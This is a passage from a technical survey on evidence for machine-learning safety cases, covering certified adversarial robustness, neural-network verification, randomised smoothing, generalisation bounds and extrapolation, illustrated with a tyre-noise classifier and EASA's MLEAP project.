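*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, 2026) places a prototype classifier behind a convolutional network φ. It relies on the composition theorem from the previous section, by which the combined model's certified radius is the classifier's certified radius divided by the Lipschitz constant L of φ. The theorem is sound, but its guarantee depends on knowing L.

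To keep L small, they add Gaussian noise to each training input x to get a neighbour y, and add a penalty to the loss:

max(0, D(φ(x), φ(y)) − L·d(x, y))

Here d is the distance between the inputs, D is the distance between their features, and L is set to 1. The penalty is zero if the features are no farther apart than the inputs.

A penalty of zero does not prove that the constant is 1, because the theorem requires the inequality to hold for every neighbour and the algorithm samples only one at a time. In an image of 784 pixels, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. Suppose φ stretches one direction fivefold and shrinks all the others to a tenth. Typical noise then shrinks to about a fifth of its size and incurs no penalty, but an attacker who finds the stretched direction can magnify a perturbation fivefold. Fewer than one noise sample in ten million would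 incur a penalty, and 50 passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images draw only three million samples. The algorithm also samples only around training inputs, so a zero penalty proves nothing about new ones.

The combination withstood attacks better than the same network without the penalty or without the prototypes, with similar accuracy on unaltered images (about 98% on MNIST and 70% on two sets of photographs). However, Khalid and Paaßen tested it only with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that increases the loss. Attacks that take many steps would probably find more errors. Khalid and Paaßen also concede that alterations a person would ignore can still change the predicted class. A safety case could combine their theorem with orthogonal layers, which would supply a proved value for L.

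Adversarial training has the same limitation. For each batch of examples, the algorithm searches for small changes that raise the loss, then trains the network on the altered examples. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the most effective defences but notes that it gives no formal guarantee. The search may miss the worst change. It also looks for only one kind of change, so the trained network can still fail against another kind, as the digit comparison in the background section showed.

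### Verifying the trained network

A verification tool takes a finished network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. For example, the tool might have to prove that the output of a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the tool first bounds the sum by 2, which is too high to prove this. It then splits the problem into x ≥ 0 and x < 0. In each half one of the terms is zero, so the sum is at most 1, which completes the proof.

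Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The tool ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties for two simplified vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, although no pixel value could change by more than 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team had put this set together and left out the easiest cases.

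Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. An assessor should be wary of that result, because the set contains almost no images with known counterexamples and would rarely expose a false proof. Ladner and colleagues recorded ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT on other problems. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one such answer, including the winner, which gave one. A team that relies on a proof should therefore run a second, independent tool. Such tools have become easier to make. Vibecheck's team created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and it came second with no incorrect answers. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output their proofs, which would let a separate program check them.

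Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results, so an output very close to the limit could cross it. Engineers should verify the deployed weights and require a margin larger than the rounding error.

Verification takes a lot of computing time even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One of the organisers, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six of these and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, and the timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing. In the worst case, a wide network for CIFAR-10, the tool certified 60% of the images and timed out on another 14%. The narrower version had a certified accuracy of 66%, but because of the timeouts nobody knows which of the two is more robust.

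Networks without such training may not be robust, in which case no tool can prove that they are. The competition tested whether small pixel changes could alter the labels that three traffic-sign classifiers, two of them over 95% accurate on German signs, gave to nine randomly chosen images. The winning tool found such changes for 36 of the 45 combinations of image and size of change, and no tool proved robustness for the other nine combinations.

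A proof of this kind supports a claim about one trained model, so the team has to repeat it after retraining. Most proofs for images also cover only the neighbourhoods of chosen test images. But if a network has few inputs, a proof can cover its whole operating domain. In one set of competition problems, tools had to determine whether safety conditions for control systems hold for every state within fixed limits, with two to six numbers describing each state. The best tools settled all twelve questions, six with a proof and six with a counterexample. This would be a realistic way to meet EASA's stability objective for a tyre-noise network with two features, but it would be much harder with 64 features.

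### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts a vote around an existing network. The system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy and outputs the most frequent class. The clouds of noise around two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so the vote shares cannot differ much. If the winning class has a true share p, its share for any input at an L2 distance of up to r is at least

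Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The class keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which gives a certified radius of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The formula requires the true share, which nobody can calculate exactly, so engineers estimate a lower limit from the votes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label. With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 98.65%, which gives a radius of about 1.1. A unanimous vote would give only 1.6, because a sample of 10,000 copies could miss labels that occur rarely. With 100,000 copies, the maximum rises to 1.9.

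The vote shares change slowly whatever network is used, because the formula holds for any network, so this property is inherent. The radius for a particular input is a statistical result about one trained model. At 99.9% confidence, up to one in a thousand certificates may be wrong, which may be too many for a system that classifies thirty images a second. The guarantee also covers only the vote, so it does not apply if a team certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the network without smoothing.

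Voting takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that used up to 100,000 forward passes per ImageNet image, or more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images. Its own method trains a second network to predict the vote, then uses held-out data to determine how much to subtract from the predictions. This method needs one forward pass per input and came within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing.

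Saving compute weakens the guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, likewise replace most of the votes with a check that takes less computation. They guarantee that, on average, the check approves a label flipped by an attacker on at most a stated share of future inputs. They set this share at 5% and point out that the guarantee does not hold separately for each class. If 5% of inputs come from driving on non-dry roads, the check could fail on all of them and still meet its target. The guarantee also requires the held-out data to resemble future inputs, which ordinary smoothing does not.

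### Certified accuracy so far

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of the stated size. The table gives the best recent results for LipNeXt, Kaulen's verified networks, and Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothing method, which first uses an image-generating model to remove noise from each copy. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller dataset with 200 classes.

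| Dataset | Route | Allowed change | Certified accuracy | Same model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1-Lipschitz network | L2 up to 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1-Lipschitz network | L2 up to 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | L2 up to 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Verification | L∞ up to 2/255 | 66.0% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Verification | L∞ up to 8/255 | 35.5% | 57.2% |
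| Tiny-ImageNet | 1-Lipschitz network | L2 up to 0.14 | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Verification | L∞ up to 1/255 | 28.4% | 41.9% |
| ImageNet | 1-Lipschitz network | L2 up to 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1-Lipschitz network | L2 up to 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | L2 up to 1.0 | 64% | 79% |

Uncertified networks are considerably more accurate than certified ones. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, without added noise, for a classifier that it uses with smoothing.

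Smoothing does much better than LipNeXt on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, although Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about nine points. Smoothing can use a powerful existing classifier, whereas LipNeXt has to be trained for the task under its constraint. However, LipNeXt's guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic, and it needs one forward pass where Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000.

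None of these figures would satisfy a demanding safety requirement for image recognition. They are also averages over all classes, whereas the tyre-noise team would need the share of non-dry recordings that no small disturbance can cause to be classified as "dry".

### Rain, blur and sensor faults

Certificates for small changes provide very little evidence of robustness to bad weather or broken sensors, because these alter an image far more than the certified radius allows. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every number changes equally, an L2 radius of 1.0 permits a change of only 0.0026 in each, or about two-thirds of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Dimming a mid-grey image by a tenth changes it by an L2 distance of 19. A single dead pixel that turns from white to black changes the image by 1.7, which is also outside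 the radius.

The network may still work in such conditions. A certificate covers the worst possible change of a given size, and dimming or random noise is usually much less harmful. Smoothing also gives some direct evidence about sensor noise, since a 99% vote shows that the network gave the same label to 99% of copies with that much Gaussian noise. Real sensor noise may have a different pattern, so the team would have to compare the two.

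Verification tools can also handle changes that are closer to physical events. In a competition set about a moving camera, the winner proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted six, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. In another set, a second network generated slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the tool had to prove that the classifier recognised every version within a given range. Several tools settled all 72 questions, proving 64 of them. A team could treat rain in the same way if it had a network that generated rain, but the proof would cover only the rain that this network can produce, so the team would still need evidence that real rain looks similar.

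*Techniques for Reliable, Safe and Robust AI Applications* (König, Copado and colleagues, 2026) treats stability under noise, partly hidden objects and changes in the environment as a matter for separate tests, alongside defences against attackers. For the tyre-noise classifier, a certificate can cover microphone noise and rounding errors if the team knows how large they are. It should not cover water on the road, because the classifier would be useless if its output stayed the same when a dry road became wet.

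## Bounding the error on data like the training data

A certificate covers inputs close to one that engineers have already checked. Claim C4 in the rewritten tyre-noise case is about new recordings: the classifier should output "dry" for at most 0.1% of those from non-dry roads. A generalisation bound can support a claim of this kind from the training data alone. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define it as an upper limit on the true error that holds with high probability:

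true error ≤ error on the training data + ε(n, δ)

The true error is the average error over the source of the data, n is the number of training examples, and ε is the largest gap the bound allows. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ = 0.05 and a team repeatedly collected new data and trained a new model, the bound would be false at most one time in twenty.

The main assumption is that the training examples and the operational inputs are independent draws from one source. Ten thousand one-second clips from a single drive are not independent, because they share the same tyres and weather. If the operational inputs come from a different source than the training data, the bound does not apply. The next section covers that case.

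### The bound for a finite family

Consider one model that the team fixed before it saw any data. Let R be its true error and R̂ its error on n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the model looks much better on these examples than it really is:

P(R − R̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

A trained model was not fixed in advance. The training algorithm searches for a model with a low error on exactly these examples, so it may pick one that was merely lucky. If the family contains N models, the chance that at least one of them is that lucky is at most N times as large. Setting N·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

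ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This limit holds for all N models at once, so it does not matter how the algorithm chose among them.

Every family is finite on a computer, because B bits of parameters allow at most 2ᴮ different models. Take a prototype model for 64 frequency bands with one prototype per class. If each prototype has a static part and two polynomial coefficients per band, the model consists of 2 × 3 × 64 = 384 numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 12,288 bits, and ln N is about 8,517. For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence,

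ε = √((8,517 + 3) / 120,000) ≈ 0.27

For a neural network with a million 32-bit weights, ln N is about 22.2 million and ε is about 13.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous.

### What the two numbers mean for the choice of technique

The formula depends only on the number of bits, so a network with 384 weights would also get 0.27, and a prototype model with 15,625 prototypes of 64 numbers each would get 13.6. The comparison therefore supports small models, and it supports prototypes only because a few of them may be enough for the task.

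The calculation behind the figure of 13.6 allows for the worst model that training could have picked from the family. Ordinary training rarely picks a model nearly that bad, so the figure is not evidence that the network generalises badly. The ordinary network in the digit comparison classified 99% of new images correctly.

A value of 0.27 is also too high for a safety case. Even with no training errors, the team could only conclude that the model misclassifies at most 27% of new recordings. A sharper argument applies in that case. A model with a true error above ε classifies all n examples correctly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). This lowers the limit to (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n, or 14%. The team would need about 8.5 million recordings from non-dry roads to reach the 0.1% in C4 this way.

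An engineer can still use the formula before training to see what would shrink the gap. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 would halve it, as would collecting four times as much data.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting models is crude, because many settings of the parameters give almost the same function. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is instead the largest number of points that the family of functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because a line can separate three points (not all in a row) however they are labelled, but any four points have a labelling that no line can produce. For linear classifiers with d input features it is d + 1. The gap shrinks roughly as the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to n.

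Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best function in the family can match random labels of +1 or −1 given to the actual training inputs. It is 1 if, for every possible labelling, some function matches perfectly. For a finite family, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives an estimate that grows with √(ln N / n), as in the formula above.

Neither measure gives a useful bound for large networks. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier evidence that networks can fit random labels and yet generalise well on real ones. A family of networks that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum, so the bound is vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues describe VC bounds for deep networks as either vacuous or intractable.

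*The Price of Robustness* improves the estimate by including the average distance S from an input to the decision boundary. Ignoring constant factors, the new estimate is better whenever S exceeds √(c/d), where d is the number of inputs and c is a constant that describes the data. This is a mild condition if d is large. However, the proof assumes isoperimetry, a condition on how the data spread out in many dimensions, and a safety case would have to defend that assumption too.

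### Margins

A wide margin can make the number of inputs irrelevant. Suppose all the data fit in a ball of radius R and a linear classifier separates the classes with a margin of at least ρ. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the VC dimension of such classifiers as essentially at most

min(d, 4R²/ρ²) + 1

With 64 frequency bands, a radius of 20 decibels and a margin of 10 decibels, this is 17 instead of 65. A margin of 2 decibels gives 65, which is no improvement. Support vector machines build on this result.

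For learning vector quantisation, the error bound uses the hypothesis margin, which also gave the certified radius. *A review of learning vector quantization classifiers* (2015) states that this bound depends on the number of prototypes but not on the number of features. A larger margin lowers the upper limit on the error, but the error itself may not fall, so the review overstates the result when it says that maximising the margin is equivalent to minimising the generalisation error. In the digit experiment, GLVQ was more accurate on new images when it had more prototypes per digit, although the bound penalises extra prototypes.

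The review also mentions a bound for a variant that learns a weight for each feature. The tyre-noise classifier has a moving prototype and a threshold, so the team would have to adapt the proof before citing either result.

Margins also help to explain why adding trees to a boosted ensemble need not cause overfitting. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) proves a limit on the error rate that has two parts. One is the share of training examples that the ensemble gets wrong or gets right by a margin of less than γ. The other grows with d/(mγ²), where d is now the VC dimension of the family of single voters and m is the number of examples. The number of voters does not appear in the limit. But the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

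### Stability of the training algorithm

Another approach is to bound how much one training example can influence the result. If replacing any single example changes the loss on any input by at most β, the average gap between true and training loss is at most β.

For example, the first stage of AGLVQ training minimises the mean squared difference between the prototype and the recordings, so a fixed prototype ends up at their average. If the team replaces one of 10,000 recordings with another that is at most 50 decibels away, the average moves by at most 50/10,000 = 0.005 decibels. By C1, the distance from any recording to the prototype also changes by at most 0.005 decibels. If the loss changes by at most 0.1 per decibel of distance, β is 0.0005. Here a property of the technique does lead to a very small gap, regardless of the number of parameters.

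The argument has two weaknesses. It applies to a loss that changes gradually, but a false "dry" appears suddenly at the threshold. It also covers only the first stage, and the later stage that separates the classes needs its own analysis.

For neural networks, β is much harder to calculate. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) compares its own formally sound bounds with earlier ones based on stability. On a small synthetic dataset, the new bounds were consistently tighter than the other sound bounds and competitive with unsound numerical estimates. They remained reasonably tight for a classifier of hateful tweets built by adding a new final part to an existing language model. A safety case should use only sound bounds, because unsound estimates can fall below the true gap.

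The team on MLEAP, EASA's research project, measured a related property directly by removing part of the data used to fine-tune a detector of aircraft damage and training it again. According to the closing presentation (EASA, 2024), accuracy for one type of dent held steady until three quarters of the data were gone. This is useful evidence about the training process, but it does not give a value for β. The presentation rates EASA's objective on the stability of the training algorithm as at high risk of being difficult to fulfil.

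### PAC-Bayes and compression

The finite-family formula treats every model as equally plausible. PAC-Bayes theory lets engineers favour some models, as long as they choose the preferences before they see the data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They write the preferences as a probability distribution P over models, and training produces another distribution, Q. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues use, the gap is at most

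√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. If P gives N models equal weight and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln N, much as before. If P is instead a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around the starting weights, and training only shifts its centre by a distance s, the divergence is s²/(2σ²), however many weights there are. A network with a million weights and a shift of 3σ therefore has a divergence of 4.5, and with the same 60,000 examples its gap is about 0.011 instead of 13.6.

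In exchange, the limit applies to a network that draws its weights at random from Q and so has to classify well with noisy weights, whereas most deployed networks have fixed weights.

Compression bounds depend on the number of bits needed to describe the model. A description of b bits limits the gap to roughly √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). A huge network can have a short description if developers start from weights they fixed beforehand, adjust only a few coefficients and round them. If the adjustment takes 320 bits to write down, the limit is about 0.04 with 60,000 examples.

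One can also describe a model by the training examples that determine it, such as the support vectors of an SVM. If 100 of the 60,000 examples determine the model, the sample-compression theorem in *Bound to Disagree* gives a gap of about 0.08, with the error measured on the other 59,900.

### The tightest bounds for images

These methods usually bound the error of a compressed or randomised model rather than the network a team wants to deploy. Bazinet and colleagues bound the network's error by using a surrogate, a second model simple enough to have a good bound. The network can be wrong only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree. Its error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, which the team can measure on unlabelled inputs.

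The table gives the limits they obtained at 99% confidence for two image classifiers. The held-out row is calculated from the measured errors, for 10,000 independent test images at the same confidence.

| Basis of the limit | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network's weights | 3 × 10⁸ % | 4 × 10²¹ % |
| Division of the inputs into regions | 87% | 91% |
| Surrogate determined by selected examples | 3.9% | 57% |
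| Surrogate with a short description | 3.5% | 35% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% | 28% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17% |
| Held-out test of the network itself | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Surrogate methods improve greatly on bounds that use the size of the weights. But the best of them trains the surrogate on a random part of the data and tests it on the rest, so it is a held-out test of the surrogate, with the disagreement between the surrogate and the network added. Testing the network directly gives a much lower bound on its error.

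### The tightest bounds for language models

Bazinet and colleagues also proved limits on the loss of two small language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The maximum possible loss was 0.18. DistilBERT had a loss of 0.012 and a proved limit of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower loss of 0.010, but its proved limit was 0.152, which is 84% of the maximum.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the strongest result for large models. Zhu, Alur and Kang studied models with billions of parameters that learn from tasks a program can mark, such as mathematics and coding. They trained a strong model in the usual way, then taught a second model to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, in the extreme case only one, and rounded those numbers. The second model keeps 84–97% of the strong model's performance, and its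 adjustment takes on average 14,796 times less space.

The bound counts only the bits of the adjustment, because the base model was fixed before this training began. It must also allow for randomness, since the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Zhu and colleagues treat the random choices as an additional input drawn from a known distribution, which makes the answer a fixed function of the question and the noise. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the base model. They also show that the penalty for complexity disappears when they evaluate the finished model on data not used to choose it.

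Language-model bounds can be non-vacuous and still very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the prediction loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. A loss of 15.62 bits is equivalent to guessing the next word or word fragment from about 50,000 options, 14.84 bits to guessing from about 29,000, and the measured loss of 7.37 bits to guessing from about 165. With less calibration data, the bound rose to 20.11 bits and was vacuous.

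An assessor should also check which model a bound covers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that earlier bounds for large language models apply to compressed versions and may be false for the originals. One such bound covers a version of LLaMA 2 with weights rounded to two bits.

### Do bounds rank models correctly?

A loose bound could still help a team choose a technique if better models had lower bounds, but experiments with deep networks give little reason to assume that they do.

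Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on pictures of clothing and calculated its path norm, a measure of the size of the weights that some theorists consider the best of its kind. With one common optimiser, the norm started at around 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With another, it fluctuated around 0.1. Reducing the second optimiser's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the norm to at least 100,000, while the test error barely changed. A team that used the path norm to compare training methods would therefore be comparing little except optimiser settings.

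Zhang and Louis found a different fault in a standard PAC-Bayes measure. The measure was less sensitive to the settings, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. They also analysed some of the tightest compression bounds. Most of each bound's value came from errors that the compression introduced, and the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data. Such a bound is valid but does not explain why the original network generalises.

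One measure, based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, did rank the datasets correctly. It ignores the optimiser by construction, so it cannot help a team choose between training methods. Zhang and Louis also calculate it with an approximation that leaves out some of what networks learn.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for models with enough parameters to fit almost any labels, no bound calculated from the training set and the trained model alone can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every source of data. Roughly, the same training set and perfectly fitted model can come from a source with a clear pattern or from one without, so a bound that is valid for both must be far above the true error when there is a pattern. Using information about the algorithm helps only partly, because if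 the algorithm is accurate on certain sources, no bound can be close to its true error on every source. A useful bound therefore needs further assumptions about the data or the technique, which the safety case should state.

### From local robustness to generalisation

The theorem by Xu and Mannor, introduced in the background section, seems to offer a direct route from robustness to generalisation. It divides the labelled inputs into K regions. If the loss at a training example differs by at most ε₀ from the loss anywhere else in its region, and no loss exceeds 1, the gap is at most

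ε₀ + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

The two-band version of the tyre-noise classifier has 200 regions, given ten intervals per band and two labels. With 60,000 examples, the second term is about 0.07. With 64 bands and only two intervals per band, there are 2⁶⁵ regions and the second term is about 29 million.

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) greatly reduces this problem. Its bound depends mainly on how many regions contain training examples, which cannot exceed the number of examples. If tyre noise occupies only a few hundred of the possible regions, the second term becomes small again.

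The first term is harder to reduce. An answer is either right or wrong, so if the decision boundary crosses a single region that contains a training example, ε₀ can jump to 1, which makes the bound vacuous. When classes overlap, as damp and dry roads may, some examples will always be close to the boundary. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (*Machine Learning*, 2025) proves that when classes overlap, the earlier bounds are vacuous even for the best possible classifier. Its new bounds depend on the model and converge to the best classifier's true error as the amount of data grows. Two of them were often non-vacuous for networks trained on ImageNet.

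In *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models*, Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2026) address the first term by counting the stable and unstable examples in each region. If 5% of the examples are unstable, a term weighted this way can be close to 0.05 instead of 1. They report that their bounds were non-vacuous for all the ImageNet models they tested, tighter than existing bounds and close to the measured errors. The models were robust networks, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones. The size of the improvement may also depend on the choice of regions. In the table above, the bound that divides the inputs into regions was 91% for CIFAR-10, where random guessing has an error of 90%.

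In the tyre-noise case, C1 and C3 could supply what such a bound needs. With a fixed prototype, C1 guarantees that two recordings in a region 2 decibels across differ by at most 2 decibels in their distance to the prototype. A recording more than 2 decibels outside the threshold therefore has the same output, "not dry", as every other recording in its region. If C3 is true, at most 1% of recordings from non-dry roads are unstable in this sense. This is a sound way to argue from an inherent property to generalisation, but it would still give a limit of around 1% or more, and C4 requires 0.1%.

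### The held-out test

A held-out test can bound the failure rate without any theory about the technique. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 10,000, this chance drops below 5% at n = 29,956, so about 30,000 cases without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one case fails, the team needs about 47,400 cases in total to support the same claim.

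This is the finite-family bound for perfect results with N = 1, because the model was fixed before the test. Since ln N is zero, the limit is ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n. To support C4, the team needs 2,995 recordings from non-dry roads without a false "dry", compared with 8.5 million if it relies on the training data and the size of the prototype model. If the model fails on some recordings, the exact binomial calculation gives a limit that no other method can improve on, as Bazinet and colleagues note.

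The test has to meet two conditions that teams easily break. The cases must be independent. If 30,000 clips come from 300 drives and the classifier tends to succeed or fail for a whole drive, the team effectively has 300 cases and can claim only that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The team must also finalise the model before the test. If it tests 20 candidates on the same data and deploys the one without failures, N is 20 and the team needs 60,000 cases instead of 30,000 to support the same claim.

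### What a theoretical bound adds

Given enough fresh data, testing will almost always give a tighter limit on the error than a theoretical bound. But engineers can calculate the finite-family bound before training, when there is no model to test and they are still choosing the family and deciding how much data to collect. The bound also holds for every model in the family, so the team can try a thousand settings on the same data without weakening it. This matters when labelled cases are hard to get, as with crashes or rare diseases, and the team cannot spare any for testing.

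For most safety cases, the disagreement bound is probably the most useful of these results. Engineers who convert a network for the target hardware can compare it with the original on unlabelled recordings, which are cheap. If the two agree on all 30,000 independent recordings, the converted network's error rate is, at 95% confidence, at most 0.01 percentage points higher than the original's. Bazinet and colleagues applied this method to language models rounded to four bits and, in the best cases, bounded the increase in error at about 2 percentage points.

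### What EASA's project found

EASA asks applicants for a quantified bound in objective LM-04, and MLEAP tested whether existing theory can provide one. The team selected 17 bounds that use the size of the model family, stability, robustness and the course of training. It calculated them for fully connected and convolutional networks, first on simple public datasets and then on aviation tasks.

Bounds calculated before training were pessimistic, and vacuous for networks with very many parameters. Those calculated after training were tighter, but still too high to give useful assurance for deep networks. The bounds were tight only for small networks with a large amount of data. EASA's presentation concludes that naively applying the bounds does not give a sufficient guarantee by itself, and that for deep networks the theory is hard to use even for comparing architectures.

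The collision-avoidance function for drones fits the favourable case best. It uses 45 networks with six hidden layers each, and its lookup tables provide about 600 million possible inputs. A bound is tight for these networks, but the team needs it least here because engineers could also check them exhaustively.

For deep networks, EASA's presentation recommends plotting learning curves, which show how the error changes during training, and comparing the errors on training and test data. Galibert and colleagues add statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers with a stated chance of including the right one. They also warn that bounds depend on assumptions about the data. MLEAP's speech-recognition task shows how much these assumptions matter. An Airbus model performed excellently on recordings from the few French airports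 that supplied its training data, but poorly on recordings from elsewhere.

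## Judging behaviour on data unlike the training data

The Airbus speech model was trained on recordings from a few French airports, which did not determine what it should output for a controller elsewhere. In such cases, the output depends on the technique's own assumptions, called its inductive bias. Engineers can study these assumptions before training, so a technique's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is often an inherent property. Whether that behaviour is correct depends on the task. Generalisation bounds cannot show that it is correct, because they apply only when new inputs come from the same source as the training data.

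### Six predictions for one small problem

Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is (v/10)², where v is the speed in km/h, and a team has exact measurements at every 10 km/h from 10 to 100 km/h. At 72 km/h the true distance is 51.8 metres, and all six techniques in the table predict between 49 and 57 metres. At 200 km/h the true distance is 400 metres, and the predictions differ widely.

| Technique | What it assumes outside the data | Prediction at 200 km/h |
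|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with a constant mean | The output returns to the mean | 38.5 m |
| Decision tree, one example per leaf | The output stays constant | 100 m |
| Nearest example | The closest example applies at any distance | 100 m |
| Linear regression | One straight line holds everywhere | 198 m |
| ReLU network | The curve continues in a straight line | about 290 m |
| Quadratic polynomial | One parabola holds everywhere | 400 m |

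A held-out test at speeds up to 100 km/h would give no warning of these differences.

The tree's last split is at 95 km/h, so every higher speed ends at the same leaf. A random forest also stays constant.

A Gaussian process treats the outputs at nearby inputs as correlated, and it predicts both a value and a variance. The value has the same form as the output of a kernel machine, with a constant m added:

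μ(v) = m + Σ αᵢ K(v, vᵢ)

In the example, m is the average training distance, 38.5 metres, and K is a Gaussian kernel with a width of 10 km/h. Between 200 km/h and the nearest training speed, K is exp(−50), which is practically zero, so the prediction is almost exactly m. The model therefore predicts that a car stops in a shorter distance from 200 km/h than from 100 km/h. Engineers can replace the constant mean with a quadratic one, which also makes the assumed relationship between speed and stopping distance visible to an assessor.

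Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost immediately outside the training range, including in networks of other depths and widths. A straight line always explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

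These networks can learn a linear function correctly everywhere only if the training data extend in every direction. The error was much larger when one input had been constant during training. Xu and colleagues also found that building the right non-linearity into the inputs or the architecture helps a network extrapolate. For braking distance, an engineer who knows the physics could use the square of the speed, v², as the input, which makes the relation linear.

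The quadratic polynomial is right only because its form matches the physics, whereas the polynomial that moves the tyre-noise prototype has no such physical basis. With the coefficients from the worked case, the loudness it predicts peaks at 300 km/h and then falls, so the operating domain has to end well below that speed.

Nearest-prototype classifiers extrapolate by assigning each input to the class of the closest prototype, however far away it is. Suppose such a classifier predicts whether a car can stop within 40 metres, with prototypes at 40 km/h for "yes" and 90 km/h for "no". It correctly outputs "no" at 200 km/h. But if a faulty sensor reports −500 km/h, it outputs "yes", because −500 is closer to 40 than to 90.

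Pretrained tabular models are harder to analyse. They are transformers trained on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new training table as input, they predict further rows without any more training. *From Tables to Time* (2025) found that one of them, TabPFN-v2, continues trends poorly. In its pretraining, each table's rows were split at random into input rows and rows to predict, so the values to predict usually fell within the range of the input rows. The bias came from these pretraining tasks, so an assessor could not have found it by reading the architecture.

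A later version, TabPFN v2.5, does better, though not well enough for exact work. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine tabular methods on tables generated from 100 families of school maths problems, with some questions whose answers lay beyond the training range. On these, TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Always predicting the training maximum gave −1.67. But TabPFN v2.5 got only 7.8% of the answers exactly right, and the tree ensembles at most 0.2%. Anyone claiming that a model "extrapolates" should therefore state the permitted error.

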